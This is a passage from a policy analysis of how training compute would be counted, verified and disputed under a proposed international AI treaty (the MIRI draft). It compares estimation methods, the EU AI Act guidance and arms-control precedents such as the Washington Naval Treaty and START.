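Hours and utilisation must also cover the same period. If the chips are idle for a fifth of the run, the developer can either leave the idle hours out or let them lower the average utilisation. A developer who does both will declare a total that is a fifth too low.

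### How far the two estimates differ

Erben and colleagues derived their 20% rule from 23 pairs of estimates in Epoch AI's database, covering models whose developers had published enough details to use both methods. The estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

The standard deviation matters more to an inspector than the average. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, but that limit can hardly hold for these 23 pairs. If 1.4 is the average of the larger estimate divided by the smaller, the limit would keep the standard deviation to about 0.5 or less, and the reported one is higher.

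Erben and colleagues also report an R² of 0.897, so one estimate predicts the other closely across the whole set. This is weaker evidence of precision if the models range from small to very large, since even a crude method can tell a 1e22 run from a 1e25 run. A cap requires a method that can tell 9e23 from 1.1e24.

All the developers in the comparison published their details voluntarily, and none had a legal limit to stay under. The results indicate how much two honest estimates may differ, but not how well the comparison would expose a false one. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a company has broken the reporting rules. That may suit the AI Act, but under a ban at 1e24 it would let a developer declare 9e23 when its chip records pointed to 8e24.

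### Averaging the two

In the body of the JRC study, Erben and colleagues combine the two estimates using their geometric mean (the square root of their product). In the annex they use the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum), without explaining the change. The harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean unless the two estimates are equal.

| Larger estimate divided by smaller | Geometric mean, as a multiple of the smaller | Harmonic mean, as a multiple of the smaller | How much lower the harmonic mean is |
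|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 43% |

When two estimates of a run's compute differ by a typical amount, the choice between their geometric and harmonic means affects whether the run exceeds the cap only in a narrow range. If the estimates are 8.5e23 and 1.19e24, the geometric mean is 1.006e24, just over the 1e24 cap, and the harmonic mean is 9.92e23, just under it. For estimates with the same ratio of 1.4, the two means fall on opposite sides of the cap only if the smaller estimate is between about 8.45e23 and 8.57e23. Drafters should specify which mean to use, but their choice makes little difference.

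For a ban, averaging the estimates at all is the bigger mistake. Averaging treats the gap between them as random error, but the gap may be work that the developer left out of its formula. Suppose the chip records indicate 1.4e24 FLOP and the developer's formula gives 7e23 because it omits a reinforcement learning stage. The geometric mean is 9.9e23, so the run counts as legal. The harmonic mean is even lower, at 9.3e23.

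A treaty would do better to use a detailed operation count as the legal figure and the hardware estimate to check for omissions. A developer can record the numbers of parameters and tokens exactly, and a detailed formula accounts for attention. Erben and colleagues caution that neither method gives the exact number of operations, because software settings and chip instructions also affect it. Those effects are presumably much smaller than an error in utilisation, which could be a factor of three.

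### How close to the cap a run can come

Because of measurement error, a declared figure near the cap can't show whether a run was legal. A larger error widens the range of figures this applies to.

| Possible error in the declared figure | Clearly legal below | Clearly illegal above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% either way | 9.5e23 | 1.05e24 |
| 30% either way | 7.7e23 | 1.43e24 |
| A factor of 1.4 | 7.1e23 | 1.4e24 |
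| A factor of 2 | 5e23 | 2e24 |

The Commission lets companies use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions and the uncertainty. It justifies this margin partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before training has finished.

Most runs are outside the zone. The example model's 4.8e23 FLOP is legal on every row of the table, and DeepSeek-V3, at about 3e24, would be illegal on every row. But a cap gives developers a reason to aim for the zone, because using less compute than the cap allows means giving up capability. A company planning a run of 9.5e23 FLOP can't use chip records alone to prove that it complies, and a hostile government can't use them to prove a breach.

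The MIRI draft contains no margin for error and doesn't specify how accurate a developer's estimate must be. Drafters could add a margin in either direction. If a run broke the agreement only when its estimate exceeded 1.3e24, developers would soon plan for 1.29e24, and the effective cap would be 1.3e24. If developers had to stay below 7.7e23 so that even a 30% error left them under the cap, the effective cap would be 7.7e23. Either way, the same dispute would arise at the new limit.

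A margin for error is more useful if it applies only to the accuser. Developers would have to stay below 1e24 by their own detailed count, while an accuser relying on outside measurements would need an estimate above, say, 1.4e24 before alleging a breach. Honest developers would then be fairly safe from accusations based on noise, although 1.4 is an average gap and some honest runs would exceed it. Cheats could use up to 40% more compute if nobody examined their records. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that is worth about four months of progress, which is tolerable in exchange for fewer false accusations.

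### The estimate before a run

The MIRI draft requires an advance report, and for ordinary pre-training a developer can easily calculate the compute from the planned parameters and tokens. Forecasting it from the hardware is harder, because the developer has to predict utilisation, usually from small trial runs.

Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each stage before training. Three to twelve months before, it knows roughly how many chips it will have and how large the model might be. One to three months before, it has a design and a rough figure for the amount of data. It does trial runs two to six weeks before the start, then commits its chips and fixes the configuration in the last two weeks. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies notify the EU in those last two weeks, when the estimate is reliable and little of the money has been spent. By then a developer can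 supply the number and type of chips for each phase, the utilisation it expects, its method of estimation, and the shortest and longest durations it plans for.

This schedule fits badly with the online version of the MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, in which the authority has thirty days to object. A developer who wants an answer before the planned start has to report at least a month ahead, when the trial runs may not have finished, so the reported figure will be provisional. Under the paper's version, inspectors could wait for the final configuration. Drafters who keep the thirty-day period could let the developer revise its estimate once, when it commits its chips.

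Once training starts, chip problems usually change the finishing date more than the FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1%. The total changes more when the developer changes the plan, for instance by adding data because the results look promising. Each extra trillion tokens adds 4.8e22 FLOP to the example model. The MIRI draft doesn't specify whether adding tokens counts as one of the small modifications that the agency approves in advance.

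A running count would make the forecast less important. Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of text. For the example model, a step that processes 16 million tokens takes 7.7e17 FLOP, and the whole run takes 625,000 steps. Developers normally store the step number with each checkpoint. The agency can ask for checkpoints at any time, so it could track the total during training and see how many steps remained before the cap.

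### Checking the figure from outside

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators compare the two estimates and ask for a justification if they differ. They concede that this can't detect fraud, since both estimates rely on information from the same company. Suppose a developer trains the example model on 31 trillion tokens, using 1,000 H100s for 702 hours at 60% utilisation. The true total is 1.5e24 FLOP. If the developer declares a third of the tokens and a utilisation of 20%, both methods give 5e23 FLOP. The regulator would have no reason to question the declaration, because the estimates match and 20% is within the normal range for utilisation.

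The MIRI draft allows the agency to rerun declared workloads, which could catch the false declaration. Inspectors would use the developer's code to train briefly from a checkpoint. A thousandth of the example model's pre-training would take sixteen H100s about 21 hours at 40% utilisation. If the code processed tokens three times as fast as the developer had claimed, 702,000 chip-hours should have covered three times as many tokens. The developer could reply that a cluster of 1,000 chips loses speed to communication between chips, so a test on more chips would be more convincing.

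The rerun also shows whether the declared data turns one checkpoint into the next. Its result would match the next checkpoint only approximately, because training on large systems doesn't give exactly the same result each time. Under the paper's version, inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, so they would have to do all this on site.

**Cloud records.** Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a customer's compute from a cloud company's records. The regulator can multiply the chips' rated speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or it can use measurements of activity, such as data traffic between chips. Both give only an upper bound on the size of a training run. Suppose a developer rented 2,000 H100s for 30 days and declared a run of 4.8e23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 2e24 FLOP. The developer may truthfully say that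 the chips spent the rest of the time serving customers.

A developer can also split a run among several cloud companies, so no single record shows all of it. Records are less reliable when the developer owns the cloud company. Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which limits what the EU can demand alone. A treaty among the states that host most of the chips would largely remove that obstacle.

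**Energy use.** A verifier can estimate chip-hours from a building's electricity use and then apply the hardware formula. Suppose each H100 draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. The example model's pre-training would then use about 404 megawatt-hours. An inspector who assumed 1 kilowatt per chip would infer 404,000 chip-hours instead of 337,000, and calculate 5.8e23 FLOP instead of 4.8e23. If the inspector also guessed 60% utilisation, the result would be 8.6e23. Energy readings are hard to hide or fake, but converting them to FLOP requires an estimate of power per chip as well as utilisation, and both are uncertain. The readings are more useful for showing that a data centre was too small to have broken the cap, or that its owner has not accounted for months of heavy use, than for measuring a run precisely.

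**Chip logs.** Erben and colleagues discuss a proposal in which chips record their own activity, inspectors read the records regularly, and governments track chips through the supply chain. This would give a verifier utilisation figures that don't depend on the developer's word. The technology isn't available yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that would hold up against a state secretly trying to defeat them, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress in the year since that estimate. They think adapting existing chips could take one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

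Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores. Scores far higher than the declared compute would predict could prompt an investigation, but they could not prove a breach, because better data or a better algorithm would also raise scores.

The two versions of the MIRI draft also differ on who may check the figures. In the paper, the agency shares information on declared runs with the United States and China so that each can verify the figures independently. In the online version from If Anyone Builds It, the authority keeps the information to itself unless it concludes that the run violates the treaty, so other governments would have to trust its calculations. The paper's approach suits two rivals that don't trust each other, but every other state would depend on the agency.

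The checks may be weakest at the sites governments worry about most. The MIRI draft allows less physical access and more automated methods at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Without on-chip logs, inspectors there might have only power and network readings, which can at best give an estimate of a run's compute to within a factor of two or three.

### Which counting rules the checks can support

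An inspector can enforce a counting rule only if the evidence shows which computation counts. The table compares the checks with the four tests for inclusion.

| Check | Operations in a declared run (MIRI draft) | Updates and model-specific inputs (JRC study) | Everything that contributed (Commission) | Tracing every computation (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing from code and token records | Yes | Yes | Only for steps on record | Only for the developer's own steps |
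| Rerunning samples | Yes | Yes | Yes, for declared jobs | No |
| Chip logs and cloud records | As a ceiling | As a ceiling | As a ceiling for chips the developer used | No |
| Energy use | As a rough ceiling | As a rough ceiling | As a rough ceiling | No |
| Test scores | Only as a reason to investigate | Only as a reason to investigate | Only as a reason to investigate | Only as a reason to investigate |

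Exclusions are hard to check by any hardware method. If the example model's developer recomputed every intermediate result to save memory, operation counters would show 6.4e23 FLOP, while the legal figure under the Commission's exemption would be 4.8e23. This gap of a third comes entirely from the rule, yet it is about as large as the average disagreement between honest estimates. An inspector would have to read the code to correct for it.

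Other exclusions depend on facts that leave no trace on the chips. Generating text looks the same whether or not the developer later publishes it, and trial runs look the same whether an engineer or a program reads the results. An inspector would need dated web pages or internal messages to decide those cases.

Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques. If drafters want exclusions anyway, they could require developers to do the excluded work on separate chips, so that each group of chips has its own logs. This may slow training, because data has to travel between the groups.

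Whether an outside check would reveal a disputed item depends on the item's size. In the abandoned-branch example, the two possible totals differ by a factor of only 1.2, well within measurement error, so enforcing a rule that counts abandoned branches would require the developer's own job records. In the example model's reinforcement learning run, adding the grader multiplies the total by 3.2, which chip logs would probably reveal. Generating the synthetic text takes about 167 times as much compute as training on the tenth that the developer keeps. If the developer generated the text on its own chips, even its electricity bill might prompt questions. If it bought the text from another company, its own chip logs and meters would show no trace of that compute.

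## Settling a disputed count

Two parties can apply the same treaty in good faith and still disagree about whether a run is legal. Suppose the developer of the example model plans a longer pre-training run, on 18.75 trillion tokens, and declares 9e23 FLOP under the 6ND rule. Its code recomputes all the intermediate results to save memory, so the chips will perform about 1.2e24 operations. The 6ND rule leaves out the repeated operations, but the MIRI draft's definition of FLOP seems to include them, which would put the run 20% over the cap.

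### A declared run under the MIRI draft

The developer's government files the advance report, with the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. An inspector who read the code would notice the recomputation. The developer could still easily fix the problem at that point by storing the results or by stopping at 15.6 trillion tokens, when the higher count reaches the cap.

Under the online version from If Anyone Builds It, a run may start without anyone having read the code if the enforcement agency stays silent for thirty days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice. A government can appeal excessive delays to the agency's director or to the Executive Council, the group of states that oversees the agency. Under the paper's version, the American and Chinese inspectors can each demand changes before they approve the run. Neither version requires anyone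 to certify the estimate, so the developer couldn't later cite the approval as proof that 9e23 was correct.

Once training starts, the agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints. It can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which do not include a rising operation count. Article VII requires owners to power off their chips if the agency can't get enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited training. An agency that doubted the count could use this power, but that would also stop everything else the chips were doing.

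A state that discovers a run above the caps must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. The article doesn't specify whether a run is above the cap once its forecast exceeds 1e24 or only once the chips have passed that point. In the example, the chips pass it five sixths of the way through the run. A government that waited until then would comply with the article's wording, and its developer would have a model trained up to the cap.

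Article IV also has no rule for a model whose training has already exceeded the cap. For an honest mistake, the obvious remedy is to delete everything after the last checkpoint below the cap, since developers already save checkpoints. Drafters could add that remedy and require developers to stop training as soon as the projected total exceeds the cap.

### Who decides the count

In the online version, the agency determines whether a declared run violates the treaty. If it finds a violation, it gives every party enough information to judge for itself. The fifteen-member Executive Council can then make its own finding and impose consequences by majority vote. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the quorum at two thirds, or ten members. If a majority of those present is enough, six states could decide that the run was illegal.

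The paper's Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to any decision. Neither country could therefore be the subject of an official finding without its consent. For a run in any other country, the two would have to agree on the count. This rule may be realistic, since neither would accept being outvoted on its own data centres, but it means the most important disputes would end in negotiation instead of a ruling.

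Under Article XI, a party that suspects a miscount first notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council can ask the agency's staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The Council can also approve a challenge inspection, by a majority in the online version and by consensus in the paper. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours.

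If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution* explains that the drafters borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and cut the deadline for clarification from ten days to five. Five days is probably enough for a developer to hand over its code and token records and for inspectors to rerun a small sample. The convention also encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI of the draft doesn't mention a court, set a deadline for the Council's decision, or provide an appeal.

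The procedure is also designed for disputes between states. A government that thinks the agency has miscounted has no clear way to challenge the figure, and the developer can't bring a case. Companies have more rights under the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission intends to reject a company's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, it sends a draft decision, lets the company see the file and respond, and gives reasons. The company's duties continue in the meantime. But these arguments are about the model's capabilities, and the guidelines have no special procedure for disputing the arithmetic.

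A treaty could set up a small standing panel of engineers, with members chosen by each side and a neutral chair, to decide how many operations a training run used. The Executive Council would have to accept that figure but would still decide how to respond. States might be more willing to accept an unfavourable count if it didn't lead automatically to a penalty.

### The presumption about superintelligence

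Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that development in breach of the training limits aims at superintelligence, unless the agency has "explicitly authorized" the development. When the presumption applies, an accuser can justify a strike under Article XII with evidence of the FLOP count and does not need evidence of what the developer was trying to build.

The clause makes sense for secret runs. A dangerous model is dangerous whether or not its developer meant to build it, and anyone caught with an undeclared run of 5e24 FLOP would claim it was a mistake. But the same clause covers a developer who declared 9e23 FLOP and left out recomputation. Under the online version, the agency may have approved the run by not responding, which is hardly explicit authorisation. Even written approval under the paper's version may not help, because it comes from American and Chinese inspectors, while the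 clause refers to authorisation by the Coalition Technical Body, and because the inspectors approved a run of 9e23 FLOP, not the larger run that took place.

The draft provides no way to rebut the presumption. In the EU, a company can rebut the presumption that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but it has to produce the evidence.

An honest developer would still have some protection. Article XII requires any forceful action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions. The state taking action must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once the agency certifies that the activity has ended. A developer could therefore usually end the crisis by halting the run. But the Executive Council reviews the use of force only afterward.

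The clause may also apply to much smaller runs, because the "limits described in Article IV" could include the reporting threshold as well as the two caps. In the synthetic-data example, a developer who counts only the fine-tuning gets 4.8e21 FLOP and files no report. An inspector who also counts the generation of the kept text gets 8.5e22 FLOP, which is above the threshold. On the broad reading, this dispute over a small fine-tuning job would create a presumption that the developer was trying to build superintelligence.

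Drafters could fix both problems by defining "limits" to mean only the caps and adding an exception: "The presumption does not apply to a run that a party reported in advance, that exceeded the cap by less than 40%, and that the party halted promptly when it learned of the excess." Such a run would still be a violation, and the Council could still require closer monitoring.

### How a lawyer would read an undefined term

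The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. China is a party, while the United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's provisions as customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties and their consistent practice in applying the treaty. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

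Article 32 allows the interpreter to use drafting records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm a reading reached under Article 31. These sources can determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result.

The MIRI draft does not define "equivalent operations", and engineers have no settled meaning for the phrase. The best evidence is the context, which favours converting by bit length, as the same article does when it rates chips. On that reading, the example model's original run would be legal even in FP32.

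An accuser would argue that the treaty's purpose calls for the strictest reading, in which an FP32 operation counts as four. But training in FP32 adds almost no capability, so the stricter count would do little to prevent superintelligence. If the agency had accepted reports based on bit length for several years without objection, that practice would also support the lower figure. A conversion table in an annex would be a better guide than past practice, because annexes are part of the context that Article 31 requires an interpreter to consider.

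The developer who left out recomputation has a weaker case. The draft bases FLOP on "the number of mathematical operations done", and a repeated operation counts under the ordinary meaning of those words. The developer could argue that "FLOP" has a special technical meaning, since researchers commonly estimate training compute with 6ND, but it would have to show that the parties intended that meaning. The run would probably be illegal unless the parties had consistently accepted 6ND estimates.

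The Vienna rules also help settle whether the lower cap on post-training covers new models, where Article IV and the drafters' notes conflict. If governments adopted the text as it stands, the notes would at best be drafting records. The words "any post-training run" are clear, so the notes probably couldn't narrow them, and the lower cap would apply to new models as well. Drafters who want to exclude new models would need to say so in the article.

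### Three precedents from arms control

Governments have dealt with similar problems when limiting weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and cruisers at 10,000. A ship's weight varies by thousands of tons depending on what it carries, so the negotiators defined a "standard displacement", the weight of the complete ship, fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores and drinking water but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". They also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. For many ships already built, the treaty avoided measurement by listing the ships to be scrapped by name, as Scher and colleagues note.

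The Washington Naval Treaty largely settled what counted toward a ship's displacement, but it provided no inspectors to check. Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the 10,000 tons they declared. The British discovered this about the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. An exact definition of training compute would similarly end arguments about how to count recomputation or attention, but it wouldn't expose a developer who understated how many tokens it trained on.

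The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew what a kiloton was but couldn't agree on how many a given test had released. They had expected some trouble, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

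American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the strength of the seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, carries these waves more efficiently than the rock under Nevada, so a formula based on American tests overstated Soviet yields. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. A protocol signed in 1990 then gave each side the right to take measurements close to any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

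The two governments ended the dispute without changing the limit. They improved the measurements, which required access to each other's test sites. An accuser who estimates training compute from outside has a similar calibration problem because they have to assume a utilisation rate. Assuming 60% for a cluster that achieves 40% overstates the run's compute by half, and neither side can correct the error without measurements from the site.

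The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but nobody could tell from outside how many a bomber would carry in a war, so the treaty assigned each bomber a number instead of measuring its load. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to twenty, and a Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry up to sixteen. These values applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and each additional one counted as the number of missiles it was equipped for. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. New START, signed in 2010, counted every deployed heavy bomber as one.

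START assigned each type of bomber a fixed number of warheads, and these numbers were deliberately inaccurate. The treaty counted 150 American bombers as 1,500 warheads, though they could have carried 3,000. The two sides could choose the numbers to favour weapons they considered less dangerous, and they accepted this undercount partly because bombers are slow and less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. Inspectors only had to count aircraft and identify their types, so the two sides no longer had to argue about loads.

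### An agreed value for compute

A compute treaty could settle a disputed count by having inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours they were available and by their rated speed. The result would be the legal count, regardless of how much computation the chips had actually performed. One H100-hour would count as about 3.56e18 FLOP, so a cap of 1e24 FLOP would equal about 281,000 H100-hours. The MIRI draft already requires states to register the type, number and serial numbers of chips in large clusters, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

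If a treaty counted every chip in a declared facility toward the cap, a thousand H100s used only to answer customers' questions would use up the cap every twelve days. The treaty would instead have to count only a separate group of chips that the developer registers for training, and inspectors would check that nobody trained on the rest.

This rule overcounts by a factor that depends on utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for large models. At 40% utilisation, the example model's pre-training would count as 1.2e24 FLOP and become illegal. Drafters could compensate by raising the cap to 2.5e24 FLOP, which at that utilisation corresponds to 1e24 actual operations.

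| Utilisation | Agreed count for a run of 4.8e23 | Largest actual run under a cap of 1e24 | Largest actual run under a cap of 2.5e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4e24 | 2e23 | 5e23 |
| 40% | 1.2e24 | 4e23 | 1e24 |
| 60% | 8e23 | 6e23 | 1.5e24 |

At either cap, a developer with efficient software could train with three times as many operations as an inefficient one. This would favour the most experienced companies, which the drafters worry about most. The higher cap would let them exceed the intended limit by half, while the lower one would stop many runs that should be legal. Developers would also have a new reason to improve utilisation. They could double their operations by training in FP8, unless drafters counted every chip at the rated speed of its shortest training format.

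In return, several disputes would disappear, because recomputation, abandoned branches, hyperparameter searches and simulators would all count automatically if they ran on the registered chips. Inspectors could also calculate the total without seeing the training code, which would be useful at military sites.

Some disputes would remain because the rule does not cover purchased text or the compute used to train a downloaded base model. It also omits rollouts and synthetic data that the developer generates on chips registered for customer service. Drafters would need to count those chips too whenever the chips' output goes into training, and inspectors would again have to trace data.

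A compromise is to make the agreed value a default. A developer who gave inspectors full access to its code and token records could use a detailed operation count instead, and everyone else's compute would be counted at the rated speed. Honest developers with sensitive sites would lose some compute, but they could decide whether secrecy was worth it. START also mixed the two methods for bombers, using agreed values up to a set number of bombers and the actual equipment beyond that.

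### Changing the rules

Any counting rule will need revision as training methods change. Article XIV of the MIRI draft lets the agency change specific definitions as well as thresholds. In the online version, a change requires a majority of the Executive Council, while in the paper, the United States and China can each veto it. The article's example is definitions "relevant to" Article IV. These presumably include the definitions of FLOP and training runs, although both are in Article II.

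A change to an article's purpose requires a formal amendment, but it isn't always clear whether a change affects the purpose. Applying the cap to a model's cumulative total would look like a new definition of "training run", but it could ban developers from continuing work that had been legal for years. In the online version, a formal amendment fails if a single state votes against it, so states would fight over how to classify a change. In the paper, the United States and China could adopt either kind of change and bind everyone else.

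Under the online version, the Council can vote on a proposed change if it hasn't reached consensus within 24 hours. That suits an emergency but is too fast for a new accounting rule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has a slower route for technical and administrative changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal's consequences and inform all parties. The executive council then has to consider the proposal within 90 days of receiving it, including whether the change is technical or administrative.

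The EU sets out its counting rule in guidelines, separately from the threshold. The European Commission can revise the guidelines whenever it considers this necessary, but it needs a more formal instrument, a delegated act, to change the 1e25 threshold. The guidelines took about three months from the start of public consultation to publication. They are easy to update because they don't bind companies, but this also means a company can ask a court to disregard them. A treaty could give its counting rules more force by putting them in a binding annex, with the test-ban treaty's longer notice period.

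Erben and colleagues consider only changes to the threshold. In their summary they suggest twice-yearly reviews of how many models exceed the threshold, how capable they are and how much algorithms have improved. Later they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because occasional reviews may miss important trends or new risks, and a permanent staff would build technical expertise. Continuous assessment makes planning harder, though, so they suggest a minimum period between changes could provide some stability.

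Twice-yearly reviews would suit a treaty cap, but the cap would fall quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the authority would have to cut a cap of 1e24 to about 5.8e23 after six months to keep the permitted capability the same. Large runs often last between two and six months, so some would begin under one cap and finish under another.

Articles III, IV and XIV of the MIRI draft have no transitional rule for runs approved before the cap or counting rules change, so a developer whose count was correct in January could be in breach by July without having changed anything. Drafters could provide that a run stays under the cap and counting rules in force when the agency approved it, unless the agency orders a pause because of what the model can do. Developers might then rush to get large runs approved just before each review, so an approval should expire if training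 doesn't start within, say, a month.
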